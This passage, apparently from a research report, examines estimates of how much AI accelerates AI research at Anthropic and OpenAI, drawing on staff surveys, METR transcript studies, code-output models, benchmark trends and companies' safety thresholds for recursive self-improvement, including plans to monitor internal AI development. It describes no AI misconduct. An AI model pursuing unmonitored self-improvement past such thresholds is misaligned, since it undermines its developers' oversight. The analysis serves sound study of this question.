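The choice of respondents matters more. Between November and February, the mean fell from 3.2x to 2.52x, although the model had improved. Anthropic had recruited mainly heavy users in November. In February it deliberately included a wider range of staff, and it attributed the lower figures to this. The AI Futures Project describes the September respondents as heavy users too, but the system card calls them only "a small number of members of technical staff". If they were ordinary users, part of the rise from 1.25x to 2x by November came from surveying heavier users.

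The starting point is uncertain because another Anthropic survey found a larger gain. In August 2025, 132 engineers and researchers reported an average gain of 50%, twice the September median, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. That survey is a better match for the April 2026 survey than the September one because it was about as large. Going from 1.5x to 4x in eight months means the gain above 1x doubled about every three months, compared with every two months if the starting point is 1.25x.

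The questions may also have changed. The April survey compared Mythos Preview with having no AI. In September, staff estimated a "productivity boost", and four of the seven added that most of it came from Claude Code rather than from the improvement over the previous model. If any of the other three counted only the improvement over their existing tools, the September figure is too low as a measure of total uplift.

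Ryan Greenblatt objected in the Redwood Research post on Mythos that a reader can't tell what the 4x means. One reading is that Anthropic would do as well with staff who had no AI but worked 4x as fast at everything. If that were true, his median forecast for an automated coder would shorten from four years to 1.3, but he thinks it is very unlikely. He guesses that the real figure is about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, and believes that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x. His guess draws on conversations with employees and his own use of AI, so it is no more a measurement than the survey is, but he defines what he is estimating.

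The February survey also asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. Five of 16 people thought that it already could, or probably could after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic followed up with all five, and each either had judged the model against an easier or different standard or became more pessimistic on reflection. In a separate survey on Mythos Preview, one of 18 people thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four more gave it at least an even chance within three months. Anthropic expected these numbers to fall after a similar follow-up but didn't do one.

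Anthropic gave more details of the Mythos survey in its next system card, for Opus 4.7. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi notes a large gap in the responses between what staff thought the model could already do and what they expected within three months. Staff were almost evenly split on whether it would manage week-long tasks with unclear instructions.

Comparable surveys from other AI companies would help to show whether Anthropic is unusual. Apart from the survey in METR's own trial, the earlier surveys that METR names for comparison all come from Anthropic, and METR hopes to put the same questions to staff at several major companies. It recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the value of others' work more soberly. Greenblatt would prefer employees who understand the different definitions of uplift, even if they aren't representative. METR would also like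 to ask respondents what they would pay to keep AI, then take it away from some of them for a month, so that people have a reason to answer honestly.

### Whether a biased survey can show the trend

The AI Futures Project argues that overestimates by Anthropic's staff distort the trend only if the bias has grown. Whether this is true depends on what kind of error stays constant. The table applies three kinds of constant error to the reported rise from 1.25x to 4x in seven months.

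| Constant error in the answers | True uplift in September 2025 | True uplift in April 2026 | Doubling time of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.25x | 4x | 2 months |
| People report four times the true gain above 1x | 1.06x | 1.75x | 2 months |
| People report 1.5 times the true multiplier | 0.83x | 2.67x | None |
| People overstate the time saved by 40 percentage points | 0.83x | 1.54x | None |

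The argument holds fully for the first kind of error. The other two kinds are two ways of describing the error in METR's first trial. Under both, AI was still slowing people down in September 2025, so there was no gain to double. AI becomes more useful over time in all three cases, but the growth rate is reliable only in the first.

Even if the trend is accurate, a forecast depends on the starting level. If the true gain is a quarter of the reported one, it must double two more times to reach any threshold, which adds ten months at Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months.

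The bias could also have grown as the tools improved. People take on more low-value tasks as AI makes them quicker to do, and METR guesses that Anthropic's staff include these tasks when they estimate their productivity. In the earlier example of the engineer, timing the new mix of tasks overstated the gain in value by a factor of about 1.2 when AI doubled the speed of pull requests, and by 1.6 when AI made them five times as fast. According to The AI Report, Anthropic's staff would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude in August 2025.

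Excitement about a new model can also inflate answers. A commenter on the Redwood Research post observed that people who have just received a new model tend to think of the tasks it has sped up, and haven't yet noticed which tasks now hold them back. Similarly, Anthropic staff made several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research contribution, but on investigation each contribution turned out to be smaller than it first seemed or of a different kind. This error might stay constant if every survey takes place soon after a new model arrives, but an unusually large improvement such as Mythos would probably increase it. People also gradually forget what working without AI was like, though it is less clear whether that raises or lowers their answers.

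Greenblatt's guesses give a rough idea of how much the bias may have grown. A reply under his post, apparently written by him, puts the uplift from Opus 4.5 at about 1.3x, compared with his guess of 1.55x for Mythos. The gains above 1x reported in the surveys were 3.3 times as large as his for Opus 4.5 and 5.5 times as large for Mythos. His figures imply that the gain doubled every five to six months, while the survey figures imply that it doubled about every three months. Part of this difference could come from comparing a median with a geometric mean.

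There is also evidence for the AI Futures Project's argument. Another commenter quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February 2026 that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. His estimates are far below what his staff reported, but they imply a similar doubling time of three to four months. The two sets of figures aren't independent, since Amodei presumably knows the survey results.

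These sources make it likely that the gain from AI at least doubled between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, but they don't determine the doubling time well enough for a forecast. Based on the raw Anthropic figures, it could be two months, while the answers from METR's respondents imply seven. In Kokotajlo's simple model, coding is fully automated once the multiplier rises from 2x to 20x, which would take 8 to 30 months over this range of doubling times.

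### Forecasting a threefold acceleration

Other surveys ask about the future pace of AI progress as a whole instead of present productivity. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions. Five of the experts had a relevant degree or research experience in machine learning, and METR notes that the expert group doesn't represent AI experts in general.

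The pilot defined a 3x acceleration by growth in effective compute. To meet the definition, effective compute must grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

| Median probability of a 3x acceleration before 2029 | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With no further assumption | 20% | 8% |
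| If AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The groups' estimates are close together in the second row, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised theirs. Both groups thought that success on day-long research tasks would reveal little, since many participants already expected it by 2027. The pilot's experts thought a 3x acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

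The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. The experts' median probabilities for four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Assuming a 3x acceleration didn't close this gap. Most experts took such an acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level general intelligence, but the superforecasters were divided. There were so few participants that any of these medians could shift if one or two people changed their minds.

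If larger training runs kept contributing at their old pace and the rest of the acceleration came from faster researchers, then under Greenblatt's rule software progress would have to run 4x as fast and researchers would have to work about 12x as fast. That is three times the average speedup that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview.

Since the pilot, AI has improved at day-long tasks much as the forecasters expected. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had passed the level it equates with eight hours of expert work on all of its open-ended AI research tasks. Staff still listed week-long tasks with unclear goals among the model's main weaknesses, and Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its overall progress by less than 2x. In June, Anthropic judged the newer Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers at automated AI research. These are Anthropic's assessments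 of its own models, and they cover only AI's contribution, while the pilot's definition also counts growth in computing power. The forecast is still unresolved because the last two-year period that could qualify begins at the start of 2027.

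## Estimates from code, transcripts and other work records

Surveys rely on memory, but speedups can also be estimated from records of the work itself. Coding agents save transcripts of their sessions, and code repositories store every change with its author and date. These records don't show how long the same work would have taken without AI, so researchers still have to estimate that.

### A language model as judge

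Tamkin and McCrory had Claude make this estimate for chatbot conversations. Amy Deng of METR adapted their method to coding agents in the transcript analysis mentioned earlier, which METR published in February 2026. She used 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of METR's technical staff ran in January.

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time people spent with AI

One language model shortened each transcript but kept the changes to the code. A second model, the judge, then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same successful output without AI. Deng told the judge to ignore failed or abandoned work, time spent setting up agents, and trivial bugs the agent had introduced. Otherwise, the estimate could count an agent's fixes to its own mistakes as time saved.

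Deng measured people's time by counting every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counts once, even if the person was directing several agents. This avoids the double counting that affected METR's follow-up trial, but it is still rough. Suppose someone types messages at 10:02, 10:07 and 10:31, and the judge estimates that the result would have taken two hours by hand. The rule counts two windows, or 20 minutes, which gives a speedup of 6x. If the person spent the gap reading the agent's code, the real time was closer to 40 minutes and the speedup closer to 3x. If someone instead types one short message per window and does other work in between, the rule overcounts their time and understates the speedup.

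Allowing for variation between days, the factors ranged from about 1.5x to 13x.

| Staff member | Main agents running at once | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Time savings factor | Factor over an eight-hour day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.3 | 11.3 | 11.6x | 11.6x |
| B | 1.5 | 4.1 | 6.3x | 3.7x |
| C | 1.4 | 3.9 | 5.1x | 3.0x |
| D | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.9x | 1.7x |
| E | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.3x | 1.9x |
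| F | 1.3 | 3.2 | 3.2x | 1.9x |
| G | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.1x | 1.2x |

The last column is a rough calculation from Deng's averages. It assumes that AI doesn't speed up the rest of an eight-hour day, and it lowers the median from 3.9x to 1.9x. Person A used Claude Code for more than eight hours a day, so the adjustment doesn't apply to them.

Person A also ran the most agents at once, often with ten or more terminal sessions open. Deng thinks parallel agents may substantially increase the time savings, though she can't show that they cause the difference, and the extra tasks may be less valuable. In one session, Person A needed only two messages to have the agent assess 23 software tools against a specification. The judge estimated that this work would take 785 minutes by hand, a time savings factor of 196. Someone working by hand might well have assessed only a few of the tools.

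### How far to trust the judge

Deng compared the judge's estimates with 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated how long 26 of their own sessions would have taken without AI, and one person estimated another eight from the finished work. On average, the judge's estimates were within a factor of two to three of the human ones. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83, compared with 0.46 to 0.48 for Claude in Tamkin and McCrory's test on software tasks.

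Tamkin and McCrory gave Claude only a title and description of each task, and compared its estimates with recorded working times. Deng gave her judge the work itself, but she compared its estimates with other estimates, because nobody had done these tasks without AI. If people and language models both overestimate how long coding by hand takes, her test would not detect the error.

The judge also gave longer times than people did in most of the 34 cases. It tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and it couldn't detect when a later session undid or repeated the work. The staff were also specialists, who would have been faster than a generic experienced engineer. When Deng asked several of them to estimate their own speedup for a few days, every answer was below the figure from the transcripts. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed, so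 a judge that gives even higher figures than people probably overestimates the speedup.

Deng therefore calls the factor a soft upper bound on the true gain in productivity. Her main reason, apart from the judge's errors, is that people use agents for work they would otherwise skip. Such work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI in the eight pull requests that one person assessed. Suppose someone spends ten hours with an agent on work that would take 40 hours without AI by the judge's estimate, and 47% of those 40 hours is work they would otherwise skip. If that part is worthless, about 21 hours of useful work remain and the factor falls from 4x to 2.1x. It is presumably worth something, so the right figure is between 2.1x and 4x.

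The transcripts cover only one tool, so the total gain could exceed this bound if AI chatbots sped up the rest of a person's work by more than the factor for coding. Deng considers this unlikely for these seven people.

### OpenAI's Codex repository

Epoch AI applied the method to people who build AI products. OpenAI develops its coding agent Codex in a public repository, and Epoch examined 7,524 pull requests merged there between April 2025 and June 2026, focusing on 41 core contributors. Epoch had three language models estimate how long each pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and used the middle estimate. It spread those hours over the days on which the contributor had saved changes.

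The repository doesn't record how long anyone worked, so Epoch couldn't calculate a time savings factor. Instead, it counted the days on which one person produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours unaided.

| Quarter | Days worked, all contributors | Days with at least 12 hours of estimated work | Days with at least 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April to June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
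| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The share of such days rose from 2% to 8% in a year. The 2% represents only two days, and the share was lower in the next two quarters, so the rise since late 2025 is better evidence than the full-year comparison. The later rise would be too large to be chance if each day were an independent observation, but the same 41 people appear repeatedly, which makes the evidence somewhat weaker.

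Some of these days may not reflect AI. An engineer who works by hand for five days, six hours a day, and saves everything on the last afternoon appears to have done 30 hours of work in one day. This probably happened in 2025 too, so it affects the level more than the trend.

Errors by the judges are a bigger problem. The three models ranked pull requests similarly by size, but for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. At that ratio, one model could estimate 30 hours of work for a day that another put at 12. A constant error would not explain the upward trend, but an error that grew over time could. For example, if AI-written code has become wordier, the judges may have counted the extra lines as extra work. Tamkin and McCrory also found that Claude overestimates how long short tasks take, which could be part of the reason the estimate for a day with fifteen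 small pull requests passes 24 hours.

Epoch, like Deng, considers its estimates an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. An example from Anthropic shows how far such estimates can exceed the time saved. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic lists the fixes among work that would not otherwise have happened. They may have been very useful, but the four-year estimate is a poor measure of their value.

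### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged 8x as much code per person per day as in 2024. Output had been flat from 2021 to 2024, so using any of those years as the baseline gives a similar multiple. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert such a share into a speedup.

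In July 2026, Kwa tried to infer researcher uplift from the 8x figure. He uses the constant-elasticity formula described earlier, but starts from how much code people produce instead of how much faster they write it:

code output = coding uplift × (coding hours with AI / coding hours before AI)

If coding becomes 8x as fast and researchers halve their coding hours, code output rises only 4x. Output therefore already reflects how people have divided their time, which in turn depends on how useful extra code is to them. If researchers divide their time sensibly, code output M, coding uplift s and researcher uplift U are related by:

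M = s^σ / U^(σ − 1)

Here σ is again the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. With M = 8 and half of working time spent on coding before AI, Kwa gets:

| σ | Coding uplift needed | Share of time on coding now | Researcher uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

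An 8x coding uplift was compatible with a researcher uplift anywhere from 1.78x to 8x, but producing 8x as much code implies an uplift between 2.56x and 3.07x. The second range is narrower because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it, so they can produce 8x as much only if coding has become far faster, which frees many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, each extra piece is worth more, but researchers now spend most of their day coding, so a much smaller speedup explains the same output.

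The offset is nearly exact only because 8 is close to e², or about 7.4. For σ near 1, the effect of σ on the estimate is proportional to (ln M)² / 2 − ln M, which is zero when M = e². A more recent figure is much further from this value. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic disclosed in its filing for a stock market listing that daily code per engineer in July to September 2026 was more than 45x the 2024 average. With M = 45, the same formulas give a researcher uplift of 3.7x at an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7x at 1 and 12.2x at 2.

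Taken at face value with σ = 1, the two figures imply that researchers became 2.4 times as productive from one quarter to the next. More likely, lines of code have become a worse measure of useful work, or the filing counts code differently. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a "contribution" to the code, and that Anthropic acknowledges that no outside party has verified several of its operating metrics.

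Kwa also uses the 8x figure to argue that σ is at least 0.5. If coding and other work were needed in fixed proportions, code output could at most have doubled, because extra code would be useless without extra work of other kinds. If σ were 0.3, Anthropic's researchers would now spend 3.5% of their time on coding, which he finds implausible. But someone who already believes σ is low could conclude that the researchers write more code than they need.

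### Corrections to the estimate

Kwa's formula treats all code alike, but AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. A second version of his model assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. For example, if low-stakes code becomes 27x as fast, high-stakes code becomes 3x as fast. Researcher uplift is then 2.33x if low-stakes code took 90% of coding time before AI, and 2.66x if it took 30%. These results also depend on how well one kind of code substitutes for the other. Varying that assumption moves the 2.33x figure by about 11% in either direction and the 2.66x figure by about 17%, so the true range is wider than these two figures suggest.

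AI may also write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers had tasks both with and without AI, and they added between 1.22x and 2.57x as many lines per task when AI was allowed. Kwa's central estimate is 1.83x, which he calls sketchy. Dividing the 8x increase in code by 1.83 leaves 4.4x, and the model with mixed code then gives a researcher uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x.

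He doubts that wordier code inflates the 8x by more than a factor of about two. Code per person was 2.5x the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8x and 8x in the next two quarters. The newer models didn't seem much wordier to him, so most of that later rise should be real. But he concedes that code could become bloated if researchers no longer have time to read it.

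The estimates could also be too low, because they assume that AI helps only with code. A 1.3x speedup on the rest of the job would raise the basic figure from 2.83x to 3.22x. Overall, Kwa thinks that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2x, and considers about 2.5x a reasonable central estimate.

Nate Rush, one of the lead researchers on METR's first trial, accepts that a 2x researcher uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from a single metric. He argues that if AI code is 1.5x as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5x than 8x. The square-root rule would then give a researcher uplift of about 1.6x.

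Rush also puts more weight than Kwa does on who the figure covers. Anthropic counts anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, including people whose work isn't research. Kwa acknowledges that the research speedup would be smaller if the gains were concentrated outside research. The 8x is also an average, and the estimated uplift is lower if the gains are uneven. In an extreme hypothetical case, one contributor in ten produces 71x as much code as before and the other nine produce the same amount as before. Average output is still 8x, but applying the square-root rule to each person gives an average uplift of 1.7x instead of 2.8x.

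Rush's objections seem strong enough that the 8x figure alone can't establish an uplift above 2x. Kwa's calculation is more useful for showing which data would settle the question. Anthropic could publish how its researchers divide their time, and it could measure wordiness by having an AI remove every unnecessary line from samples of old human code and new AI code.

### What each kind of record leaves out

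Transcripts omit the hours people spend away from the agent and the tasks they never gave it because they expected it to fail. Deng's data also exclude confidential sessions and use of other AI tools.

Merged pull requests omit code that people write and then discard. This matters more for research than for product development, because a team can learn a great deal from a failed experiment without merging any code. For one METR staff member, the number of lines committed each day explained only about 46% of the variation in the judge's estimates, partly because some code never gets committed.

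Line counts are the easiest records to collect, but they don't show what the code does or how long people took to produce it. Records of AI's share of the work don't show how long the work took either. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index that Anthropic built from Slack messages and other internal documents. By this index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervised, and working this way could take more or less time than doing the task by hand.

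Deng proposes checking the transcript method against a randomized trial to see whether the time savings factor predicts the uplift the trial measures.

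## Whether whole laboratories are advancing faster

Transcripts and code counts describe people at work, but they can't show whether a company's AI models are improving faster than they would without AI's help. AI companies have to judge this because their own safety policies call for stronger precautions once AI speeds up AI research by a stated amount.

### Thresholds in safety policies

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, the company described itself in April 2026 as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace. The qualifications narrow the threshold a good deal. A burst of progress after one lucky discovery isn't sustained, extra speed from new chips or new staff isn't attributable to AI, and faster coding counts only as far as it makes the models improve faster. By the time it crosses this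 line, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. AI reaches "High" when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. That is closer to adding staff than to speeding up research, and the framework attaches no multiplier to it. "Critical" requires either an AI that surpasses human research scientists or a lasting fivefold speedup, in which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

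A threshold turns the multiplier back into a yes-or-no question. Anthropic would be below the threshold at 1.9x and above it at 2.1x. Telling those two values apart requires measuring the multiplier to within a few per cent, but current estimates could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

Kwa objects that Anthropic's threshold leaves out growth in computing power and would therefore trigger late. By Greenblatt's rule, reaching the threshold takes a researcher uplift of about 3.5x, which Kwa thinks basically requires AI to do more than 90% of the coding. In his example of an eightfold rise in compute, software progress would already be about five times as fast when the threshold is reached. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the threshold is for. A company that wants to know when AI has begun to drive its own improvement is right to leave out growth in compute. But if the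 worry is that safety work can't keep up with new models, the total pace of progress matters.

### Anthropic's findings in 2026

Anthropic gave little evidence for its April finding, explaining only that the acceleration was mostly in engineering rather than in research judgement.

Anthropic's August risk report exists in a public and a private version, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI that had not yet reached 2x. In the private one, its central estimate was just below 2x. It considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x. METR, which read both versions, calculated that one of the private indicators implied 1.97x and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". According to KSL's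 *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had by 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Kwa had guessed in the same month that this might happen in the next year or so.

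In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5x or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 then gave an acceleration of 1.7x. In November, METR published its own estimate of about 2x.

| Document | Finding |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview card, April | AI's contribution well short of 2x |
| Risk report, August, public version | AI's contribution not yet 2x |
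| Risk report, August, private version | AI's contribution just below 2x, possibly above |
| Opus 5.5 card, September | Speedup of at least 1.5x |
| Haiku 5.5 card | Acceleration of 1.7x |
| METR's assessment, November | Acceleration of about 2x, possibly 1.3x or 3x |

The April and August findings concern how much AI contributes, while the figures for Haiku 5.5 and from METR compare the current pace of improvement with an earlier one and include every cause of the change. The rows therefore don't form a single series, and they don't show that AI's contribution rose from 1.5x to 2x in the autumn.

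### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

For the November assessment, METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees to Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, as Bot Mutiny reports in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about fifteen interviews. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From this and other evidence, METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025.

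*Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7x for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic has not released. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October. Outsiders who look only at released models therefore see less of the acceleration. In thezvi's view, these outsiders could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress has otherwise not changed.

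The result depends on how one draws the trend. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1x to 2.9x under other analysis choices. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4x. METR suggests that this is lower than 1.9x either because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the steep rise since then isn't real. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. It adds that the index covers only tasks that are easy to check.

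Weaker evidence also supports this finding. In informal polls, staff estimated their own productivity gain from the best internal model at about 12x, which METR treats as very weak evidence. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its result.

Most readers can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to a redaction notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. The redacted material therefore probably doesn't contain decisive proof. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder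 of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands against its threshold.

METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report had also relied on private material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a version of the report that included five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

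### From an acceleration of 2x to a multiplier

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. Rodriguez says hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

A doubled pace of which AI caused 80% is not yet a multiplier of 2x. Set the old pace at 1 and the new one at 2. If AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, Anthropic without AI would now be moving at 1.2:

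multiplier = pace with AI now / pace without AI now = 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.67x

With the same 80%, METR's range of 1.3x to 3x for the acceleration gives multipliers from 1.23x to 2.14x.

The calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing before October 2025. If AI was already making progress 1.1x as fast in the earlier period, the pace without AI in that period was 0.91 instead of 1. The pace without AI would now be 1.11, and the multiplier 1.8x. If ideas had also become harder to find since then, the pace without AI would be lower and the multiplier higher still.

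With Greenblatt's split between algorithms and training compute, an overall multiplier of 1.67x corresponds to a software multiplier of 2x and a researcher uplift of about 3.5x. That uplift is well above Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x for spring 2026, though Anthropic's models have improved since then. It is far below the 12x that staff report.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on how the threshold is read. Kwa counts only software progress, and on that reading METR's central figures put the company almost exactly at the threshold. Greenblatt also counts larger training runs, and on that reading 1.67x falls short. A third reading requires only that progress has doubled and that AI is the main cause, in which case Anthropic has probably crossed. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thinks it has. Because the same data give three different answers, defining the threshold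 more exactly should come before collecting better data.

### Three company figures that are not multipliers

AI companies also publish figures that look like speedup multipliers but measure something else.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research that Claude "led", which was 26% in August 2026. If that 26% now took people no time and nothing else had changed, the speedup would be 1 / 0.74, or 1.35x. If people spent as long supervising the work as they used to spend doing it, there would be no speedup. The real multiplier could also be well above 1.35x, because AI helps with the other 74%. According to METR, people at Anthropic said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them and that fully autonomous contributions matter less so far, so the index leaves out most of the gain.

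thezvi quotes an extrapolation of the index by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. This extends about six months of data by more than a year. It also assumes that the last tasks are no harder to hand over than the first.

Anthropic has reported that Claude rewrote code that trains an AI model and made it run 52 times as fast. This 52x measures the speed of the program, not the speed of research. If a researcher spent 52 minutes a day waiting for such a program and seven hours on other work, the new code would cut the wait to one minute and the day's work from 472 minutes to 421, a speedup of 1.12x. METR's fixed research task also involved speeding up a training script, but its 1.8x compares people's working hours, so it is a research speedup multiplier.

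In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days while people direct it. The announcement describes a level of ability, but it doesn't establish how often the system succeeds, how long people spend checking its work, or what share of research consists of such tasks. With such a system, OpenAI's multiplier could be 1.1x or 2x. Its next goal, a system that does the work of an AI researcher by March 2028, is also a level of ability. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI sees "strong progress" towards it.

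Another such claim had appeared by 24 November. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) lists a TechCrunch headline in which Anthropic warns that it is very close to "self-building AI". Being close to that capability doesn't determine the pace of progress either.

### The trend in public benchmarks

If AI were making AI research much faster everywhere, public measures of progress should show it. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most suitable measure because a steady rise in points corresponds to steady exponential growth in effective compute. In its forecasting model, the AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. If research sped up, the index would rise faster.

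Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Coding agents were not yet in wide use, so something else must have caused most of that acceleration. Since then, the best score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year, with no clear further change in pace.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam considers this strong evidence against an imminent intelligence explosion. He expects very rapid but not runaway progress. Noahpinion summarizes his case in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. Naam argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. He also argues that each gain in ability adds less speed than the last, so keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. He sees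 no sign yet that progress is accelerating, and estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is just to sustain itself.

In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* added data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam looked at the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time in real research work. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark results would predict. He argues that benchmarks need tasks a computer can grade, so they favor clear-cut problems and leave out the mess of real work. This is a good reason to doubt the forecasts of fully autonomous AI researchers, but it is weaker evidence about today's multiplier, since AI can speed people up a great deal without finishing long tasks alone. Naam used little or no Anthropic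 data because, he says, the company hasn't released anything as detailed as OpenAI has.

The public trend is also too imprecise to show a small speedup. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. But the AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 in August 2026, shortly before Astra came out, which makes the rise over that year only 11 points. A single release can therefore raise the estimated rate by almost half. If AI's contribution had grown steadily from nothing to 1.2x over the year, it would have averaged 1.1x and added about 1.5 points, too little to detect in such data. A multiplier of 2x throughout the year would have added about 15 points, which would be easy to detect unless something else was also slowing progress.

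Defenders of a larger effect reply that other changes probably offset it. If ideas are getting harder to find, the multiplier can be well above 1x without any observed acceleration. Slower growth in compute could also hide the effect. Suppose that, of 15 points of progress a year, 5 used to come from larger training runs and 10 from better software. If slower compute growth reduces the first contribution to 2 points, while AI makes software progress 1.3x as fast and raises the second to 13, the total is still 15.

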